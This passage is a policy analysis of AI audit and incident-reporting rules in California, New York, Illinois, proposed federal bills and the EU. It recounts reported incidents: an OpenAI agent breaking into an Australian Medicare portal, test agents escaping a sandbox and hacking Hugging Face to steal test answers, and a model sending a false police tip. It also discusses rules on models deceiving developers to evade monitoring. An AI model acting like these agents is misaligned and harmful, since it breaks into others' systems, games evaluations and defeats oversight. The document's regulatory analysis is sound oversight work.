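Federal capacity isn't assured either. Bullock concedes that the June draft's value depended on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The federal government can build a better audit program than Illinois can, but it may not do so, which is a reason to let state audits continue until federal ones are working.

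### When a second audit adds something

A developer could soon face an Illinois audit, two federal reviews and a European evaluation. Whether having all four is wasteful depends on how much the auditors' methods differ.

Suppose a developer's safeguards have ten weaknesses, and an audit has a 60 percent chance of finding each one. A first audit finds six on average. A second auditor who reads the same documents with the same checklist will find roughly the same six, so the repeat audit adds little or nothing new and gives one more firm access to the developer's secrets. A second auditor who works independently, for instance by attacking the model, will on average find 60 percent of the remaining four, which brings the total to 8.4. If each audit costs $2 million, the first costs about $333,000 per weakness and the independent second audit about $833,000 per new weakness. The higher price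 may be worth paying if one of the weaknesses could lead to an epidemic.

An Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would probably overlap heavily. Their requirements for auditors are nearly identical, and both use the phrase "demonstrated competence". The same firm could well do both audits. The federal assessment adds a judgment of adequacy, and a European evaluation adds tests of the model by outsiders.

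Deemed compliance can prevent duplicate audits while preserving the extra scrutiny a state requires. Illinois could accept a federal compliance audit as meeting its own requirement and ask for additional work only where its law went further. Similarly, a state insurance regulator can accept a financial examination by an insurer's home state if the home state's insurance department is accredited.

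If Congress made Illinois accept a federal audit that was less frequent or less independent than its own, deemed compliance would amount to a ceiling on the state's audit standards. A federal audit should therefore count only for the questions it covers, and only if it is at least as rigorous as the audit it replaces. If Illinois required audits every six months and federal law required them yearly, the federal report could serve as one of the state's two each year.

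### Minimums for rigor, one license for auditors

A federal minimum suits rules on audit frequency and auditors' access, because a developer can comply with different states' rules by meeting the strictest one. A developer audited every six months also satisfies a state that requires annual audits. If one state requires developers to let auditors read documents and another also requires them to let auditors question engineers, a developer can satisfy both states by allowing both.

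Most rules on auditor independence can also be ranked by strictness. For example, a ban on all other business between auditor and client is stricter than a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. Rules that have the government assign the auditor are an exception. If the federal government and California each assigned one, the developer would have to admit two auditors, even if the two governments' rules were identical. To avoid this, the governments would need a shared list of auditors and a single body to assign them.

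Auditors should be licensed nationally. The July bill would require applicants to submit their tests and methods, their staff's qualifications, their subcontractors and their plans for keeping up with the technology. Few organizations can do this work, and requiring them to apply in ten states would reduce the number further. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Trahan promising developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", which is the right aim for licensing.

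With a single license, one lenient licensing office could also weaken audits everywhere. Under the July bill, state attorneys general can request assessment reports and challenge redactions as too broad, but the Under Secretary decides those disputes. Only federal officials have an express right to the unredacted reports. Congress could let states see the unredacted reports under the same security rules and demand a review of an assessor's license.

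Reports also need one format, so that officials can compare developers and see whether a weakness has persisted from one audit to the next. The July bill authorizes the Under Secretary to set that format. A state that asked additional questions could receive the answers in an annex, so the auditor would not have to rewrite the rest of the report.

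## Rules on reporting AI incidents

Auditors visit on a schedule, so months can pass before they learn that a model has done something dangerous. Lawmakers write incident reporting rules to get that news to a government within days. Existing and proposed rules differ in which events count, how soon a developer must report them, who receives the report and what the penalty is for failing to report.

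### What each rule requires

The three state frontier laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
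3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law requires a developer to report an event that has hurt nobody only if it involves deception. The July FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories but drops the injury requirement from the first and third. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four categories then require no harm. The June draft's definition left out deception, but the July one covers nearly everything in California's and more, so it is stricter than California's.

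The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. A provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty will have little effect before December 2027, when the delayed rules on high-risk systems begin. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

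| Rule | Does it require harm? | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours | State agencies | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act, June | Not in general | 15 days | CAISI | $1 million per violation per day |
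| FRONTIER Act, July | Only for catastrophic harm | 72 hours | Under Secretary for AI Security | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, including breaches of rights | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Varies by country |

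SB 53 and both federal bills shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under SB 53 and the July bill, that urgent report goes to the police or, in California, another suitable authority.

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. A company could delay a report to California by treating its investigation as unfinished, but this would be harder under the federal wording.

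The reports can be very short. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena would want much more, including what instructions the model had, which safeguards the developer had switched off and how long the developer took to notice the incident. The July bill lets the Under Secretary require such details by regulation, whereas SB 53 fixes the list in the statute.

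Both laws keep the reports confidential. California exempts them from its public records act, and the FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know. California would publish only anonymized totals once a year starting in January 2027, and the federal government would do the same starting in January 2028.

Trahan's November revision widens the federal reporting duty again. Her list of additions includes near misses, deception of developers, and incidents that a developer should have known about. The July text already covers deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so how much the deception item adds depends on whether the new text keeps that risk condition.

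### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by a second, Services Australia. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

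Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found in a review of "billions" of agent runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
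- On September 11, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff noticed it during a daily check of the inbox.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still objected to the delay, Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

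The email was sent 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by day 54, 29 days before the email. A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and the email. No deadline would have shortened the time the email spent in the inbox or the week Services Australia took to pass the news on.

### Whether any rule would have required a report

California's response to a larger attack suggests that it would not have required a report on this one. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. According to KQED, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, taking more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. It also reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold"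 for a report under SB 53.

If the Hugging Face attack fell short of the reporting threshold, the Medicare breach almost certainly did too. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The case for deception is weaker with Medicare, because the agent tricked a government server and nothing in the released account shows that it tried to hide this from OpenAI.

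The federal bills would have left more room for argument. Both treat loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but the July bill does not define the phrase. An official could say that OpenAI lost control when its agent attacked a site that nobody had told it to attack. OpenAI could answer that it could have stopped the agent at any time but was not watching.

In Europe, the incident might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the act did not cover an unreleased agent because it regulates models on the EU market. The rules for high-risk systems would not have applied, because nobody was selling the agent for a use the EU lists as high-risk.

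The next table is based on the assumptions that each rule was in force and that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12. If OpenAI knew earlier, the dates would be earlier too.

| Rule | Reportable? | Due date if so | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | August 27 | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Almost certainly not | August 15 | State agencies |
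| Great American AI Act, June | Arguable, as loss of control | August 27 | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Arguable, as loss of control | August 15 | Under Secretary |
| Trahan's revision, November | Probably, as a near miss | Possibly before August 12 | Federal government |
| EU code of practice | Arguable, as a cybersecurity breach | August 17 | AI Office |
| EU high-risk rules | No | None | None |

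OpenAI's email of September 10 would have been late under every deadline in the table. But the state laws failed because of how they define a reportable incident. Even if California had cut its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, OpenAI would not have had to report to the state. With the 15-day deadline unchanged, a report would have been due two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia if California's definition had covered any unauthorized break-in by a frontier model.

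That report would have gone to California officials, though. SB 53 lets them pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has attacked. State data breach laws, by contrast, exist to warn the people affected. Congress could add a similar duty for AI incidents, because the owner is often the only party able to fix the vulnerability. This would not duplicate any existing requirement.

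The November language on what a developer should have known addresses the first 54 days. If the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid it by never reviewing its agents' activity. A company that searches billions of runs creates legal duties for itself. Asking what the company should have known removes the advantage of not looking, but it also invites hindsight, because a break-in that looks obvious in September may have been one line among billions in June. A rule requiring developers to check [their agents' logs](#) at set intervals would be easier to follow and enforce.

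### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed a smaller case in October 2026. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

No rule in the table would clearly have required a report. The tip hurt nobody, put no model weights at risk and did not deceive Anthropic. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training took no more than 10²⁶ operations, it isn't a frontier model under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold.

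That result is defensible for reports to a state emergency office, which would learn little about catastrophe from one piece of spam. The police had a different interest, because a believable false tip could lead detectives to investigate an innocent person. A duty to notify the affected party would have helped the police without lowering the threshold for reports to regulators. A near-miss rule might also cover the case, unless Congress limits near misses to events that could have ended in catastrophe.

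### What cybersecurity shows about duplicate reports

When governments add reporting duties one at a time, companies end up with many inconsistent rules, as has already happened with cyberattacks. In a September 2023 report, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal duties to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. The duties differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting period began and what information companies had to provide. The department recommended a model definition, a 72-hour deadline and a common form, and suggested that agencies consider a single website for reports.

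Congress tried to make reporting rules more consistent in March 2022 with a law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies. The law requires companies to report attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. A company can skip that report if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. It then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

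A law to simplify reporting went more than three and a half years without taking full effect. AI bills that immediately displace state duties run a similar risk. The FRONTIER Act would leave a gap for incident reports, as it would for frameworks and audits, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a reporting channel.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency would run. A bank that suffers a data breach can owe separate reports under privacy, cybersecurity and financial law. Under the proposal, it would file them through one portal, which would send the information to the right authorities. The proposal covers five laws, and the EU AI Act is not among them. Its design is still useful for American legislators because the laws would stay separate and each authority would keep its own powers.

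Duplicate reporting is less of a burden for frontier developers than for banks or hospitals, because there are few developers and few incidents. Suppose a developer has five reportable incidents a year, owes each report to four offices and spends 20 hours on each form. The total is 400 hours a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The timing matters more than the total, because in the first three days after a break-in, the engineers who can explain it are usually the ones trying to stop it, and filling out four differently worded forms takes them away from that work.

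One event can also produce reports from two organizations. If an AI agent broke into an American hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack under cybersecurity and health privacy rules, and the developer might have to report it under AI law. Officials would need a way to match these reports, such as a shared reference number. A common AI form should therefore use the same dates, technical terms and severity ratings as the cyber forms where possible.

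### How California can accept a federal report

SB 53 can already prevent duplicate reports through deemed compliance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The document must also aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any reports to California.

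A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's, and breaking the federal standard counts as a violation of SB 53. California's attorney general could seek a penalty for a missed federal report even if federal officials chose not to act. If the federal standard later becomes weaker than California's, the office must revoke the designation, and the state duty applies again.

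The designation mechanism has had little to apply to so far. The obvious candidate would be a federal statute requiring frontier developers to report these incidents, but Congress has not passed one. The July FRONTIER Act would not have given the mechanism a role either, because the bill would have displaced the state reporting duty outright.

The mechanism could become important under the November revision, which leaves stricter state rules in force. A 72-hour federal duty with the July definition would be stricter than SB 53 on both deadline and coverage, so California could accept it. The June draft would have been a harder case because it matched California's deadlines but omitted deception, and the office would have had to decide whether it was still substantially equivalent.

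California's approach could leave the state enforcing a reporting duty without seeing the reports developers file, if the federal office does not share them. The state could ask for copies as part of the arrangement, but the statute does not make this a condition.

### A shared form or a single federal duty

A single federal reporting duty would give developers one definition of an incident, one deadline and one recipient. It would also send reports to the level of government most able to act on them. Bullock's point about federal capacity applies to responding to incidents at least as much as to auditing. For example, a state agency that learned of a stolen model would probably have to contact the federal government anyway.

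AI incident reporting rules could also pass as a separate bill. Senator Jerry Moran proposed one in June 2026, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that he thought keeping it separate would improve its chances of bipartisan support.

But reporting to a single office does little good if that office doesn't act on the report. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat in an inbox for a day and a half and took another week to reach the prime minister's office, even though nobody involved was hostile to the news. A commerce secretary who doubted that AI was dangerous could let reports sit much longer. The July bill would reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. It would not let states require reports on other kinds of incidents or set shorter deadlines.

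That freedom has already been useful for definitions. The states required reports of deceptive models. The June draft left that requirement out, and the July bill restored it. Under a uniform rule, a state that noticed a similar omission could only ask Congress to fix it.

Congress could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by creating one form and one secure portal, sending copies to the states automatically, and leaving stricter state deadlines in force. A developer that owed one state a report in 72 hours and another in 15 days would file once, within 72 hours. The technical task is modest because California already runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

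States could add a category as an extra box on the common form. This would burden developers less than a competing definition, because they would not have to compare two overlapping texts under time pressure. The federal definition would need to be broad for this to work well. If it were as narrow as today's state definition, every state would have reason to add boxes, and the form would soon differ from state to state.

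The strictest state would in effect set the national deadline, just as it would set the retention period for logs, and a six-hour deadline could lead developers to guess. A two-stage report would limit the guesswork. The developer would first send a few lines with the date, the model and the systems affected, then a full account after the emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest this where early reporting would interfere with the response, and the European code works similarly, with an initial report, regular updates and a final report. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already let developers amend their first reports.

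A shared portal would attract hackers because it would contain details of unfixed flaws. Copying every report to 50 states would increase the danger. Congress could send states the short notice at once and keep the technical details in one secure system that cleared state officials could consult. Access should not depend on federal officials' case-by-case permission, which would have the same weakness as California's car waivers.

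### Why small numbers should stay together

Serious AI incidents are rare enough that each report contains much of what is known about the problem. Suppose three incidents in a year have the same cause, such as a flaw in software that many developers use to confine their agents. If each report goes to one of three offices at random, there is only a 1 in 9 chance that the same office receives all three. There is a 2 in 9 chance that each office receives exactly one, in which case every office would see what looks like an isolated mishap.

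When two governments define reportable incidents differently, as the June draft and SB 53 did, the reports are split between their offices. An analyst looking for a link between a stolen model and a deceptive one would have needed both governments' files. Overlapping duties do not split the reports when the definitions match, because each office then receives all of them.

Dividing authority by subject would also scatter reports. If developers reported incidents during development to Washington and incidents during use to the states, someone would have to decide which category the Medicare breach fell into. The agent was internal and lacked public safeguards, which suggests development, but it was doing ordinary research on the open internet when it attacked, which suggests use. A developer could spend the first three days after an incident working out where to report it.

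Secrecy can keep offices from seeing each other's reports even when the law allows sharing. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict sharing developers' assessments of internal use, because the most capable models often stay inside the company for months and the federal government may need to know about them. They also note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. If OpenAI had filed a report of the Medicare breach in Europe, the Australian government could have received it in August under such an agreement.

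The public would also learn more from a common pool of reports. If California receives two reports in a year, its office may be unable to describe them without revealing which companies sent them, and SB 53 forbids it to disclose trade secrets or security weaknesses. With 30 reports from across the country, an agency could publish how many involved agents escaping their test environments, how long developers took to notice, and whether either number was falling.
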